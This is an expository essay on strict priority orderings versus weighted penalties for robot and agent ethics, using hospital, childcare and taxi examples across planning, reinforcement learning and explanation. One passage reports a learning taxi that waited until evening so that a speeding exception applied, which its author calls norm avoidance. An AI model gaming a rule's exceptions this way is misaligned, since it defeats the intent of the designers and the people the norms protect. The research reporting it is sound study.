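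When a robot ignores small chances of danger, its choices can depend on whether the limit applies to each action or to a series of actions. Suppose a shortcut has a 0.1% chance of danger per trip, and the robot ignores chances below 1%. If the limit applies to each trip, the robot can take the shortcut every time, although the chance of at least one danger over a thousand trips is 63%. If the limit applies to all the trips together, the robot must refuse the eleventh trip, even though it is no more dangerous than the first, because the chance of at least one danger rises from 0.996% over ten trips to 1.09% over eleven.

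The threshold causes the problem, not risk itself. Without a threshold, each rule gives the same answer for one trip as for a thousand independent trips. The weighted robot compares 0.006 with 1 and takes the short cut every time, while the strict robot asks every time.

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) defends theories that prohibit kinds of action. One individualist reply is that the prohibition protects each person separately, so whether it is permissible to shoot one skier depends on the evidence about him, not on the chance that at least one of two strangers is innocent. This works well for the skiers, and also for the robot if every trip puts a different patient at risk, since each patient then faces only a 0.1% risk. It fails if the same nurse works on the short cut every day, because her total risk is 63%. Even with a thousand different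 patients, the hospital can expect about one to be endangered, and its managers will want to prevent that whoever the patient is.

Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral Priorities under Risk* (2018) defends strict priorities more generally, arguing that they can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations when combined with existing tools from decision theory. One such tool is to evaluate a whole policy instead of one action at a time. A designer could limit the chance of danger to 1% per year and let the robot look for the best policy within that limit. The robot could then take the short cut ten times a year, for urgent deliveries. The eleventh trip is no longer a puzzle because the robot chooses a policy for the whole year rather than deciding on each trip separately.

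This is the best version of the threshold reply, but the ranking of values doesn't determine the 1% or the year. The designer has to choose both, much as the designer of a weighted rule has to choose an exchange rate. Another problem is that a robot that ignores danger below the limit would prefer a policy with a 0.9% chance of danger to one with a 0.1% chance if the riskier policy prevented a single late delivery. The designer can add a penalty for danger below the limit to avoid this, but the robot would then be using weights within a strict limit.

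### Best cases, worst cases and blame

Sometimes the robot has no probabilities to work with, especially when the outcome depends on what other people do. Grandi and colleagues extend ranked values to several agents who don't know each other's plans. An agent can compare two plans by the best course of events each could lead to, or by the worst.

They try both on the childcare robot. This time, the robot starts with two toys, and the children, Adam and Beth, can move toys too. If two agents try to take the same toy from the same owner at once, the toy stays where it is. The ranked values are the same as before. If a planner controlled the robot and both children, the robot could give each child one toy and satisfy all the values.

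When the robot controls only its own actions, comparing the worst cases of its plans doesn't help it choose. Whatever the robot does, Adam can block every move by grabbing at the same toy while Beth moves toys around in ways that violate as many values as possible, so all the plans have an equally bad worst case. Comparing best cases is more useful, because a plan in which the robot takes a toy from a child violates the ban on taking toys even if everyone else behaves perfectly. That plan therefore ranks below one that involves no taking.

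Comparing best cases can also fail to separate plans. If several agents share the goal of emptying a bin, doing nothing has the same best case as emptying it, because another agent might empty it. Grandi and colleagues prove that best-case comparison never distinguishes between plans when every plan could turn out as well as possible, and that worst-case comparison never does when every plan could turn out as badly as possible.

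They therefore add two forms of blame. An agent is *passively* blameworthy for a violation if it could have prevented it by acting differently, given what the others did. It is *actively* blameworthy if its own plan made the violation unavoidable, whatever the others did. An agent risks passive blame if it leaves the bin full, but not if it empties it. A robot that takes a toy is blameworthy in both senses, but a robot that takes nothing is blameworthy in neither if Beth grabs Adam's toy.

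That last verdict depends on how the value is worded. The value forbids the *act* of taking, so Beth violates it as soon as she tries, and the robot can't prevent that. If the value were "no toy changes hands by being taken", the robot would be passively blameworthy for standing by, because it could have blocked Beth by grabbing at Adam's toy too.

Grandi and colleagues show that checking for blame is PSPACE-complete, as are best-case and worst-case comparison, but they don't turn blame into a full rule for comparing plans. Every known method for problems this hard can take exponentially long as the problem grows. When the outcomes are known, comparing two plans takes only polynomial time.

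None of these methods uses probabilities, and Grandi and colleagues still assume that actions have certain effects. Applying them to the short cut means treating chance as if it were another agent:

| Rule | 20% chance of danger | 10% chance | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty, danger weight 6 | Ask | Short cut | Short cut |
| Strict ordering of expected violations | Ask | Ask | Ask |
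| The same, ignoring chances below 1% | Ask | Ask | Short cut |
| Best case | Short cut | Short cut | Short cut |
| Worst case | Ask | Ask | Ask |

A robot that assumes the best case ignores a possible danger however likely it is, and a robot that assumes the worst case treats the danger as certain. When the robot has probabilities, using them is better than making either assumption.

### Judging a choice from each possible outcome

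*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) uses probabilities and builds on hypothetical retrospection, a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which the decision-maker imagines looking back on a choice from each of its possible outcomes. In the paper's example, a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If the company makes the beauty product, it regrets missing the chance to save lives, but if it researches the drug and fails, it has nothing to regret, because the risk was worth taking given what it knew.

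Their program can judge policies by several moral theories, such as utilitarianism or an absolute ban on stealing, and the people responsible for the system can rank these theories or leave them equal. A policy here is a plan that says what to do in each situation that might arise. The program works as follows:

1. For every policy and every way it could turn out, form the argument that choosing this policy was right.
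2. Let an outcome of a rival policy attack that argument if, by some theory, the rival outcome is better and the rival policy could also be *expected* to be better.
3. Cancel the attack if a higher-ranked theory expects the attacked policy to be better than the rival.
4. Multiply the probability of each outcome by the number of attacks on it, add up the results, and choose the policy with the lowest total.

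In the hospital, let one theory care only about danger and another only about delay. If they have equal rank, the dangerous outcome of the short cut attracts one attack, for a total of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Asking has one outcome, a certain delay, and both outcomes of the short cut attack it, for a total of 2. The robot takes the short cut. (The total is 2 instead of 1 only because the short cut can turn out in two ways, which seems an odd reason to count a delay twice.)

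If the danger theory ranks higher, it cancels both attacks on asking. Asking then has a total of 0 and the shortcut has 0.1, so the robot asks. With a one-in-a-million chance of danger, the totals are 0 and 0.000001, and the robot still asks. Hypothetical retrospection weighs theories of equal rank against each other, but between ranks it is as sensitive to tiny chances as a plain strict ordering.

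The same thing happens in an experiment by Kolker and colleagues. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. New insulin arrives in 200 minutes. In every ten-minute step, the chance of dying is 60% for Hal if he has no insulin and 10% for Carla if he has taken hers. Hal also has a 20% chance of being caught on the way.

When the two lives were ranked equally, the program chose stealing, with a total of 0.109. Stealing improved Hal's expected score from −10.2 to −8.9 and worsened Carla's from 0 to −1.1. The program also chose stealing when Hal's life was ranked first, since any chance of saving him justified the risk to her. When Carla's life was ranked first, Hal had to wait at home because no risk to her was permissible. The total was 0 in both ranked versions, so it no longer indicated a dilemma, as it had when the lives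 were ranked equally.

When Kolker and colleagues added an absolute rule against stealing at the same rank as the two lives, the program still chose to steal, but the total rose to 0.237. Under a milder rule that allows stealing with compensation, the total was 0.147, and Hal left Carla the larger of two sums of money. They read this as a partial recovery. But the milder version also ranks Carla's life below Hal's, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from the compensation.

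The program took less than a tenth of a second on this problem, which has 286 combinations of situation and time. Kolker and colleagues expect its running time and memory use to grow exponentially and recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### Learning ranked norms by trial and error

To plan with probabilities, a robot must know how likely each outcome of its actions is. If it doesn't, it can use reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns which actions lead to the most reward over time. A designer who wants the robot to respect ranked values can convert the ranking into penalties or keep violations separate from the reward.

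Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, convert a ranking of norms into penalties. They write a temporal logic formula that defines what violates each norm, and the agent incurs a penalty each time it violates one. The designer supplies only the order of the norms. Before training, a program works out which policies could be best under some set of positive weights and finds the one that respects the order. It then solves a linear program for the smallest penalties that make this policy score higher than all the others.

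They prove that any policy that is optimal under these penalties minimizes expected violations of the highest-priority norm, then of the next norm among the policies that tie on the first, and so on. Penalties can achieve this because a finite environment has only finitely many fixed policies, but a new environment may need larger penalties.

The proof also concerns *discounted* violations, which count for less the later they happen. With a discount of 1% per step, a violation a hundred steps away counts as about 0.37 of a violation now. Two such violations count for less than one immediate violation, so the guaranteed policy doesn't always have the fewest violations.

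Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on a simulated merchant who collects wood and ore on a small map and sells them at a market. The merchant must reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid dangerous areas. The only way to the market leads through one such area. With only the danger norm, the merchant circled near home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed the unavoidable area and stayed out of a second one, even though the route through that one had more to collect.

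The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though the deadline is the more important norm. The less important norm can have the larger penalty because a penalty has to make up for the rewards at stake and for how often the agent would otherwise violate the norm.

In two further tests, the merchant gave up its goods when bandits attacked, as a norm for that situation required, and adapted when a permission to collect wood took effect partway through. These are demonstrations in a single small world. Calculating just the first pair of penalties took about two and a half hours on one core of a server processor, which Neufeld and colleagues consider a large amount of computation.

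*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes an agent that learns separate estimates of the reward and the number of norm violations to expect from each action onward. The agent first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward. Alcaraz avoids combining the two estimates because if rewards have no upper limit, a large enough reward could always outweigh a violation. His basic version treats all norms as equally important, so it has two levels, norms and task. He notes that a designer could rank the norms by giving each its own estimate.

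In his example, an automated taxi sees a customer by the road. Stopping there has an expected reward of 100 and driving on at 70 km/h has one of 80, but each involves one violation. Driving on to a nearby parking spot involves no violations, and has an expected reward of 60 at 50 km/h or 40 at 30 km/h. The taxi drives to the spot at 50 km/h because that has the higher reward of the two options without violations.

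Learned estimates are never exact, which is a problem for a rule that acts on the smallest difference. Alcaraz points out that the agent could discard an action because its estimate is 0.998 and another's is 0.999, although the two are practically the same. He therefore proposes a variant that keeps every action within a fixed margin of the best. Take these three actions:

| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
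|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | 1 | 20 |
| c | 0.2 | 15 |

The strict rule picks a. With a margin of 0.3, the agent keeps a and c and picks c for its higher reward.

Because the agent measures the margin from the best action available, options that it would never choose can affect its choice. Suppose a fourth action, d, has 0.4 expected violations and a reward of 30. With a, c and d available, d is outside the margin and the agent picks c. If a becomes unavailable, c is the best remaining action, with 0.2 expected violations, so d falls within the margin and the agent picks d. The agent also applies the margin separately at every step, so small risks can add up over a journey, as they do with a threshold per trip.

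Alcaraz tested both versions with a simulated taxi on a ten-by-ten grid. The norms forbade driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road, except in some circumstances. After two million learning steps, the strict agent committed no violations and earned 77 of a possible 79 points in one version of the task and the maximum of 140.5 in another. On a map with a short cut across a small piece of pavement, the agent with a margin of one violation took the short cut and earned more than the strict agent, which kept to the norms.

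These results come from small simulations, and Alcaraz leaves formal guarantees to future work. The norm against speeding had an exception for a taxi running late with a passenger in the evening. In one otherwise successful run, where waiting carried no penalty, the agent learned to wait until evening before picking anybody up so that it could then speed without a violation. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. Ranking the norms above the reward doesn't prevent it, because the agent committed no violations.

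## Should one grave violation outweigh any number of minor ones?

When a robot knows what each plan will cause and has a short list of values, its designer can write a strict priority ordering as a set of weights. The designer can therefore use weights without letting minor violations add up to more than a grave one. Weighted penalties differ from a strict ordering only if the designer picks weights that allow this, and whether to allow it is a moral question.

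Suppose the hospital robot has to cross the building at night and can either squeeze past a patient, leaving a bruise, or rattle through a ward and wake everyone there. "Hurt nobody" is on level 1, "wake nobody" is on level 2, and the robot counts each person it affects. Under the strict ordering, it goes through the ward, whether that wakes two patients or two hundred. Most people would probably agree with that choice if the injury were a broken hip, but many would disagree when it is only a bruise.

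### The case for putting safety strictly first

Grandi and colleagues chose ranks so that no amount of politeness could override safety. They don't argue for this aim, but philosophers have. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that equipment in a television station has fallen on a technician, Jones, and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once means interrupting a football match that a huge audience is watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as Jones's.

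The best-known use of strict priorities in philosophy is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls ranked equal basic liberties, such as freedom of speech and conscience, above economic and social advantages, so a society may limit a liberty only for the sake of liberty, not to make people richer. He called this ranking a lexical order. He thought the priority held only once a society was well enough off for people to exercise their liberties. He also conceded that a lexical order can't be strictly correct in general, though he considered it a useful approximation under the right conditions.

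Benavoli and colleagues want instructions that encode moral principles, such as being honest and harmless, to take strict priority over users' instructions. If the instructions had fixed weights instead, a user could get a system to break a principle by making enough requests.

### The case for letting small harms add up

Alastair Norcross argued in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that enough headaches can be worse than a death. One of his points is that we already accept such trades. A lower speed limit would save lives, but most people don't think it is wrong to keep a higher one for convenience. A defender of strict priority can reply that speed limits involve small risks to many people, while Jones's shocks are certain.

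Norcross's other argument, which doesn't depend on risk, uses a chain of harms, each a little milder than the one before. Suppose ten sprained wrists are worse than one broken hip, ten bruises are worse than one sprained wrist, and waking ten patients is worse than one bruise. Then waking a thousand patients is worse than one broken hip. To avoid this, a defender of strict priority has to reject one of the steps and say that one harm outweighs any number of the next. That may be plausible if the two harms differ in kind, as a lasting injury and a passing discomfort do. But the critic can add steps until neighbouring harms are almost alike, and then the line looks arbitrary wherever the defender draws it.

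Fixed weights have the opposite problem. Whatever weights the designer picks, the robot will leave Jones where he is if enough viewers would be disappointed. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to accept a sharp line somewhere in the chain.

Baum and colleagues, whose care robot adds up its reasons, note that other settings may need reasons that silence other reasons. Silencing is stronger than outranking, because a silenced reason can't even break a tie. In an emergency, for instance, the annoyance that a horn causes might count for nothing.

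Critics of strict priority also object that the lower values only break ties. This objection is more serious when plans rarely tie on the higher values. Rawls recognized the problem and wanted the higher principles to make limited demands that people could meet, since otherwise the lower ones would never affect a decision. The hospital robot's list meets this condition, because the robot can usually choose between several safe plans. A list headed by "reduce the patients' pain as much as possible" would not, because plans hardly ever tie on a graded value. Values at the top of a ranking should therefore set limits that several plans can meet.

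Another complaint is that ranks don't show how much more important one value is than another. Someone who believes in strict priority doesn't need this information to choose between plans with known outcomes, because no number of lower-level violations could outweigh a higher-level one. But other people may need it. A nurse who could send a porter to fetch the blood has to know whether a late delivery is a nuisance or a disaster, and she can't tell that from its rank.

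### Splitting a value or sharing a level

Dennis and colleagues use a ranking that puts humans strictly before the robot. They concede that it may be acceptable for a robot to move "too close" to a human if this prevents the robot's own destruction, but their program can't allow it because of this ranking.

A designer can fix this by splitting harms by severity and ranking them separately, with injury to a human first, then destruction of the robot, then coming too close to a human. The strict ordering now gives the answer that Dennis and colleagues wanted. Their example therefore counts against ranking all harms to humans above all harms to robots, but not against strict priority itself.

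Their program also lets harms to different humans add up. In his original description, Winfield suggested scores of 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. If the program used these scores with a larger group, three collisions would total 12 and one fall 10, so the robot would let one person fall to spare three others a collision. A designer who wanted to prevent this would have to put falls on a higher priority level than collisions.

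Splitting doesn't solve the problem of the bruise, however. The table shows what the robot does under four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Bruise 1 or wake 1 | Bruise 1 or wake 200 | Bruise 200 or wake 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruising ranks above waking | Wake 1 | Wake 200 | Wake 1 |
| Waking ranks above bruising | Bruise 1 | Bruise 1 | Bruise 200 |
| Same level, count comparison | Either | Bruise 1 | Wake 1 |
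| Same level, a bruise weighs 20 and a waking weighs 1 | Wake 1 | Bruise 1 | Wake 1 |

If a bruise is worse than one waking but not worse than two hundred, only the mixed rule in the last row, which uses weights inside a level, gives the right answer every time. Count comparison treats one bruise as equal to one waking, which is seldom what people want. Listing "bruise nobody" twenty times would change that rate, but it is equivalent to giving the rule a weight of 20.

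Another option is to keep the strict ordering and add "never wake more than 50 patients" to level 1. With 50 patients in the ward, the robot wakes them all to avoid the bruise. With 51, each route has one violation on level 1, so level 2 decides and the robot bruises the patient. This lets minor violations add up without any weights, but only at one threshold, so a route that wakes 51 patients is no better on level 1 than one that wakes 500.

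### Moving the goals up for an urgent delivery

A designer can also change the ranking to suit the occasion. In the 2022 model by Grandi and colleagues, the robot's degree of morality, written μ, is the level at which its goals enter the ranking. If the values alone occupy $m$ levels, μ can be any whole number from 1 to $m+1$, and a lower μ gives the goals a higher priority.

The hospital robot has two levels of values besides its goals, so μ can be 1, 2 or 3:

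| μ | Order of priority | Far from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Danger, annoyance, goals | Ask (level 2 decides) | Ask (level 1 decides) |
| 2 | Danger, goals, annoyance | Horn (level 2 decides) | Ask (level 1 decides) |
| 1 | Goals, danger, annoyance | Horn (level 1 decides) | Horn (level 1 decides) |

For an urgent delivery, μ is 2, so the robot sounds the horn unless it is near the theatre. If μ were 1, which Grandi and colleagues advise against, it would sound the horn near the theatre too.

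Changing μ from 3 to 2 makes the robot hurry without any risk that a badly chosen weight will override safety. But one late delivery then outweighs any number of annoyed people, so the robot would sound its horn at a crowd of fifty to save a few seconds. Suppose a weighted rule instead gave a delay a weight of 5 and each annoyed person a weight of 3. The robot would then sound the horn if that would annoy only one person, but ask if it would annoy two, because 6 is more than 5.

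The goals also move up or down in priority together. If "save battery power" were one of them, an urgent delivery would put saving power above courtesy as well. The model has no rule for setting μ, so a person or another program has to decide which deliveries are urgent.

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) object to how a learning agent by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues ranks its values. They draw on metanormative theory, the philosophical study of what standards such as morality and self-interest have in common. One of the agent's values is "achievement", meaning the agent's own objective. Achievement can't have the top rank, but it can rank above some moral values. Knoks and Slavkovik regard achievement as a matter of self-interest, so they think such an agent will sometimes act in its own interest instead of doing what is right.

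Whether this objection applies to the hospital robot depends on whom the goal serves. A patient in surgery needs the blood, and that need matters morally at least as much as somebody's annoyance at a horn. The robot arguably does the right thing at the lower setting, so the name "degree of morality" is misleading here. The objection applies to a robot that hurries only to finish its round sooner.

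A designer could avoid the problem by adding the value "no patient in surgery waits for blood" and ranking it permanently above courtesy. This value wouldn't apply to routine deliveries, so the ranking would never have to change. But the designer would have to decide whether it should rank below "never do anything dangerous" when the patient could die without the blood.

### One ranking for every situation

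Knoks and Slavkovik also object to ranking all values in a single order, because this fixes their relative importance in every situation. They use Peter Singer's example of someone who can either save a drowning child or keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner. The child's welfare clearly matters more here, but they say the promise might matter more in other situations, and a single order can't reflect that.

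They don't describe such a situation, but the promise could be to drive the friend to hospital, and the child could want help with a puzzle. The order changes here because the stakes do, so splitting the values by severity is enough. The designer can rank saving lives first, then keeping important promises, then helping with small things.

Other reversals depend on the circumstances. Dennis and colleagues mention robots in the home, where privacy and reporting can conflict, and admit that their language can't distinguish between contexts. Whether such a robot should tell the family about a resident's fall may depend on whether the resident is conscious and whether they have asked it not to. The designer can write these conditions into the value, for example "never report a fall against the resident's wishes unless the resident is unconscious". But the list of conditions soon grows. *Lexicographic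 Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) considers the same approach for vehicles, such as a rule that allows a car into the bike lane to avoid a crash, and concludes that listing every combination of conflicting rules is often intractable.

Trevor Bench-Capon and Sanjay Modgil, who work on legal and moral reasoning in software, think nobody can foresee all the exceptions. *When and How to Violate Norms* gives the example of bollards that keep vehicles out of a park to protect visitors. If a visitor has a heart attack, the bollards also keep out the ambulance. Bench-Capon and Modgil propose that a program should reason about the values a rule serves, so that it can tell when to break the rule.

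Their main example is a British driver who comes up behind a stationary obstacle. The law requires keeping left, which serves both safety and progress. Stopping behind the obstacle is safe but makes no progress. Moving to the right restores progress but risks a head-on collision if another car is coming. A driver who ranks safety above progress therefore waits when there is oncoming traffic and changes lanes when there isn't. The same ranking leads to different choices in different situations, so the driver needs no list of exceptions to "keep left".

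This is a good but partial reply to Knoks and Slavkovik. A ranking of general aims needs fewer exceptions than a ranking of specific rules, but it requires the robot to predict how each action will affect safety, which is much harder than checking whether it is in the left lane. It also doesn't help when the order of the aims themselves changes, as it may with privacy and reporting.

Fixed weights have the same weakness. If a broken promise weighs twice as much as a small unkindness, it does so on every occasion. So the objection gives a designer no reason to switch from ranks to fixed weights. Under either rule, the designer can let the context change the settings, as Montreuil and colleagues did with the penalties in their household planner. Knoks and Slavkovik also object to single totals. They argue that moral reasons normally come in different kinds, so we should expect them to be more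 than numbers we can always add up. In this respect, they prefer Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' agent, which keeps a separate score for each value.

### Where an ordering or a set of weights could come from

Grandi and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a robot should learn its values or have them imposed on it. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) criticizes an earlier system, which used weighted moral values to decide between norms, because its designers chose the values arbitrarily and without help from ethicists. It also questions whether those values would form the total order that the system assumed.

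Bench-Capon and Modgil propose that an ordering is acceptable only if nobody ranks their own lesser values above more important values of other people. They also require equality, so if life ranks highest, it must not matter whose life it is. The test allows a robot to save itself from destruction by coming too close to a human, since it only forbids putting one's own *lesser* values first. However, they also remark that a software agent's life has little value because the agent is easy to replace, so a robot's survival may rank low unless its loss would harm somebody.

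They apply the test to the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. The ant has stored food for the winter, and the grasshopper, who sang all summer, begs for some. If the choice is between the ant's pleasure and the grasshopper's life, the ant has to share. But refusing could also count as justice, since the grasshopper knew winter was coming, and sharing as mercy. An ordering that puts justice first is then easier to defend. The verdict depends on how one describes the values as well as how one ranks them, so a designer can pass the test by choosing favorable descriptions.

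Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, say that morality may dictate only a partial order of values, so several full orderings can be acceptable. They suggest looking to society for the rest of the order. Court decisions often show which of two values a judge put first, and fables are meant to teach such preferences. One program they describe, AGATHA, builds theories to explain a set of cases and refines them until it finds the value ordering that explains the cases best. They advise against data mining because it finds rules that many cases support and could miss an important exception set by a single high court precedent. They also warn that giving every agent the same ordering would impose the designer's view of morality.

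A designer can also learn about weights from court decisions. A decision that one danger is worse than three annoyances is consistent with a strict ordering, but also with any weights that make a danger more than three times as bad as an annoyance. Later decisions can raise that minimum ratio, but no number of them can show that a danger outweighs any number of annoyances, so a designer who wants strict priority has to defend it on principle. A single decision that enough annoyances outweigh a danger is incompatible with a strict ordering of the two.

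A hospital could also set an ordering by asking the people who deal with the robot which of two violations is worse. To set weights, it would have to ask them how many violations of one kind are as bad as one of another, which is harder to answer with any confidence.

Disagreement causes trouble for both methods. Suppose patients, nurses and surgeons form three equal groups with these priorities:

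| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Quiet | Privacy | Speed |
| Nurses | Privacy | Speed | Quiet |
| Surgeons | Speed | Quiet | Privacy |

Two of the three groups rank quiet above privacy, two rank privacy above speed, and two rank speed above quiet. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle and give no ordering. The hospital could put all three values on one level, but the robot would then treat them as equally important, which none of the groups believes.

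Averaging people's weights always gives an answer, but the answer can depend on which harm the hospital uses as the unit. Suppose a nurse thinks one annoyance is as bad as four delays, and a surgeon thinks one delay is as bad as four annoyances. Measured in delays, an annoyance counts as 4 for the nurse and 0.25 for the surgeon, an average of 2.125, so annoyances look worse. Measured in annoyances, a delay also averages 2.125, so delays look worse. Multiplying the nurse's and surgeon's values and taking the square root gives 1 in either unit. This method gives their opinions equal weight, and the hospital still has to decide whether it should.

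## Which rule gives the simpler explanation of a choice?

A surgeon waiting for blood may want to know why the robot asked someone to move when it could have sounded its horn. The answer would be a contrastive explanation, which addresses the question "why this plan rather than that one?" Grandi and colleagues concede that even people find it hard to explain briefly why they chose a plan, but they consider the contrastive question easier. They argue that under a strict priority ordering, a single value or set of values always decides between two plans, so the answer is simple to compute and easy to understand. They give this argument in a few lines and don't spell out a procedure, but one follows from their definitions.

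### Naming the deciding level

To explain why it preferred plan A to plan B, the robot can do the following:

1. List the values that each plan violates, level by level.
2. Go down from level 1 to the deciding level.
3. Name the values on that level that B violates and A doesn't.
4. Stop.

For a routine delivery far from the operating theatre, this gives "I asked because the horn would have annoyed people." If the surgeon objects that the blood is late, the robot can add that not annoying people ranks above being on time. Near the theatre, the answer is "I asked because the horn is dangerous here." The robot leaves out that the horn would also have annoyed people there, because annoyance is on level 2.

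Anyone who knows that the robot uses a strict ordering can also infer from these answers that nothing on the lower levels could have changed its choice, because those levels only break ties. Even if the horn had been the only way to deliver the blood on time and meet five other goals, the robot would still have asked.

### Explaining a weighted total

A robot that uses a weighted penalty sum instead cancels the violations that both plans share, lists the rest on each side with their weights, and compares the sums. Far from the theatre, with the usual weights, its answer is "The horn would have annoyed people, a penalty of 3, and asking only makes the blood late, a penalty of 1." This is almost as short as the other explanation.

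The weighted explanation gets longer when each plan violates several values. Suppose the robot has to cross the hospital at night, either through a ward or through the main hall:

| Value | Penalty for the ward | Penalty for the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Never wake a patient | 6 | 0 |
| Never intrude on a patient's privacy | 5 | 0 |
| Arrive without delay | 0 | 4 |
| Never hold up the staff lift | 0 | 4 |
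| Keep enough charge for the next delivery | 0 | 4 |
| Never cross a wet floor | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 14 |

The wet floor adds the same penalty to both routes, so it cancels. That leaves 11 for the ward and 12 for the hall, and the robot goes through the ward. No single value decides this. The two heaviest violations both count against the ward, but the robot would have gone through the hall if any one of the hall's three other violations had been absent. A full explanation has to include five values, their weights and two sums.

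Researchers who study learning agents can shorten such lists by splitting an agent's reward into parts, comparing two actions part by part, and reporting only what is needed to justify the choice. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing et al., 2022) describes one version, the minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps the fewest advantages whose total passes a threshold. If the threshold is the total of the chosen action's disadvantages, the ward's advantages must add up to more than 11. It has three advantages of 4 each, and any two total only 8, so the robot has to mention all three. If a delay had a weight of 12, it would be enough on its own.

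Another method replaces the sum with a chain of small trades. Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps*, propose explanations of this kind for choices based on added scores. One chain for the night delivery starts from the hall:

1. Replace the delay and the wet floor with waking a patient. This is equally bad, 6 for 6.
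2. Replace waking a patient with intruding on a patient's privacy. This is slightly better, 5 for 6.
3. Replace the held-up lift and the low battery with waking a patient and crossing a wet floor. This is equally bad, 8 for 8.

The result is the ward route. Each step is easier to judge than the whole comparison, but the chain passes through two imaginary routes. Belahcene and colleagues show that such explanations can be arbitrarily long, although their length is limited when each criterion has only two reference levels.

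Now suppose the robot uses a strict ordering with the same order of importance, and the three values with a weight of 4 share a level. The ward has the violation profile (1, 1, 0, 1) and the hall has (0, 0, 3, 1). The robot goes through the hall and explains, "The ward route would have woken a patient." This explanation is much shorter because the delay, the lift and the battery had no influence on the decision, but it explains the opposite choice. If those factors should have had some influence, the robot chose badly, even though its explanation is simple.

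### The same explanation from a weighted robot

The weights in the night delivery let lesser violations add up to more than a serious one. Priority-preserving weights prevent this, so the one-level explanation is also true of a weighted robot that uses them. The hospital robot's weights of 6, 3, 1 and 1 are priority-preserving. It can say "I asked because the horn would have annoyed people" without mentioning a number, and, as with a strict ordering, nothing on a lower level could have changed the choice.

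Suppose the chosen plan is better by inclusion comparison. Once the shared violations cancel, the rejected plan has at least one violation left on the deciding level, and the chosen plan has none on that level or any higher one. With priority-preserving weights, that one violation outweighs all the chosen plan's remaining violations. The minimal sufficient explanation is therefore a single violation on the deciding level, and a program can find it from the weights alone, without any information about the levels.

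Psychologists know the same equivalence from research on human choice. People using the Take The Best rule compare two options one cue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and stop at the first cue that favors one of them. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) calls this a "one-reason" rule and contrasts it with a weighted sum, which uses all the cues. But *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) treats Take The Best as equivalent to a sum with weights such as powers of 2, so a weighted sum can also base a choice on a single cue.

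So the advantage that Grandi and colleagues claim comes from the structure of the priorities, not from the absence of numbers. A defender of the strict ordering could object that the weighted robot didn't decide on one level, because it added up everything. Baum and colleagues similarly worry that when a system's reasoning is hidden, an explanation constructed afterwards may not reflect its true reasons. But the weights here are not hidden, and anybody can use them to prove that the lower levels could not have changed the choice. A strict robot may also evaluate more than its explanation mentions. To prove that comparing two plans is quick, Grandi and colleagues use a procedure that evaluates every value for both plans.

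The strict ordering does have the practical advantage that its levels are written down. Before a weighted robot gives a one-level explanation, a program has to check that its weights are priority-preserving, and repeat the check whenever the designer adds a value. If an annoyance had a weight of 1.5, the robot could still truthfully say that it asked because the horn would have annoyed people. But a listener would be wrong to conclude that no failure on level 3 could outweigh an annoyance, because missing both goals would carry a total penalty of 2.

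Some of the brevity comes from the question, whichever rule the robot uses. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, treats a contrastive question as a filter on a longer explanation. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, the concepts in which these programs represent their decisions.) In his example, an agent fetches its own staff card in order to get coffee from the office kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

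- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- Its own card was available.
- A staff card was available.
- A colleague called Ann, who has a coffee machine, was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

If the question is why the robot got its own card instead of a colleague's, the explanation needs only the facts that its own card was available and that it preferred that card, because everything else would have been the same with either card. Winikoff compared contrastive explanations like this one with full explanations on 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans, and found that the contrastive ones were significantly shorter. Leaving out the violations that both options share shortens a weighted explanation in the same way.

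### Where one level is not enough

Grandi and colleagues allow for "a single value or set of values", and the set can be large. Suppose level 2 contains twelve courtesies, and one plan violates four of them while the other violates five different ones. Under count comparison, an explanation has to cover nine values, and the first plan is chosen because four is less than five. This is a weighted explanation in which every weight is 1. Anyone who asks why blocking a doorway counts as much as waking a patient is asking about a weight, even though the designer never wrote one down.

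A designer can avoid this by giving every value its own level, as Take The Best does with cues. *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features* (2014) points out that Take The Best can't handle criteria of equal importance and proposes rules that can. For a robot with thirty values, the designer would have to decide which of any two matters more, even when there is no good answer.

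Comparing violations by count can also make a one-level explanation misleading. When the childcare robot gives its only toy to Adam to keep the floor tidy, tidiness decides the choice only because the robot treats leaving Beth without a toy and leaving Adam without one as a tie. Beth's parents would probably want to know about that tie first. When different violations offset each other at a level above the deciding one, the robot should mention them, which makes the explanation longer.

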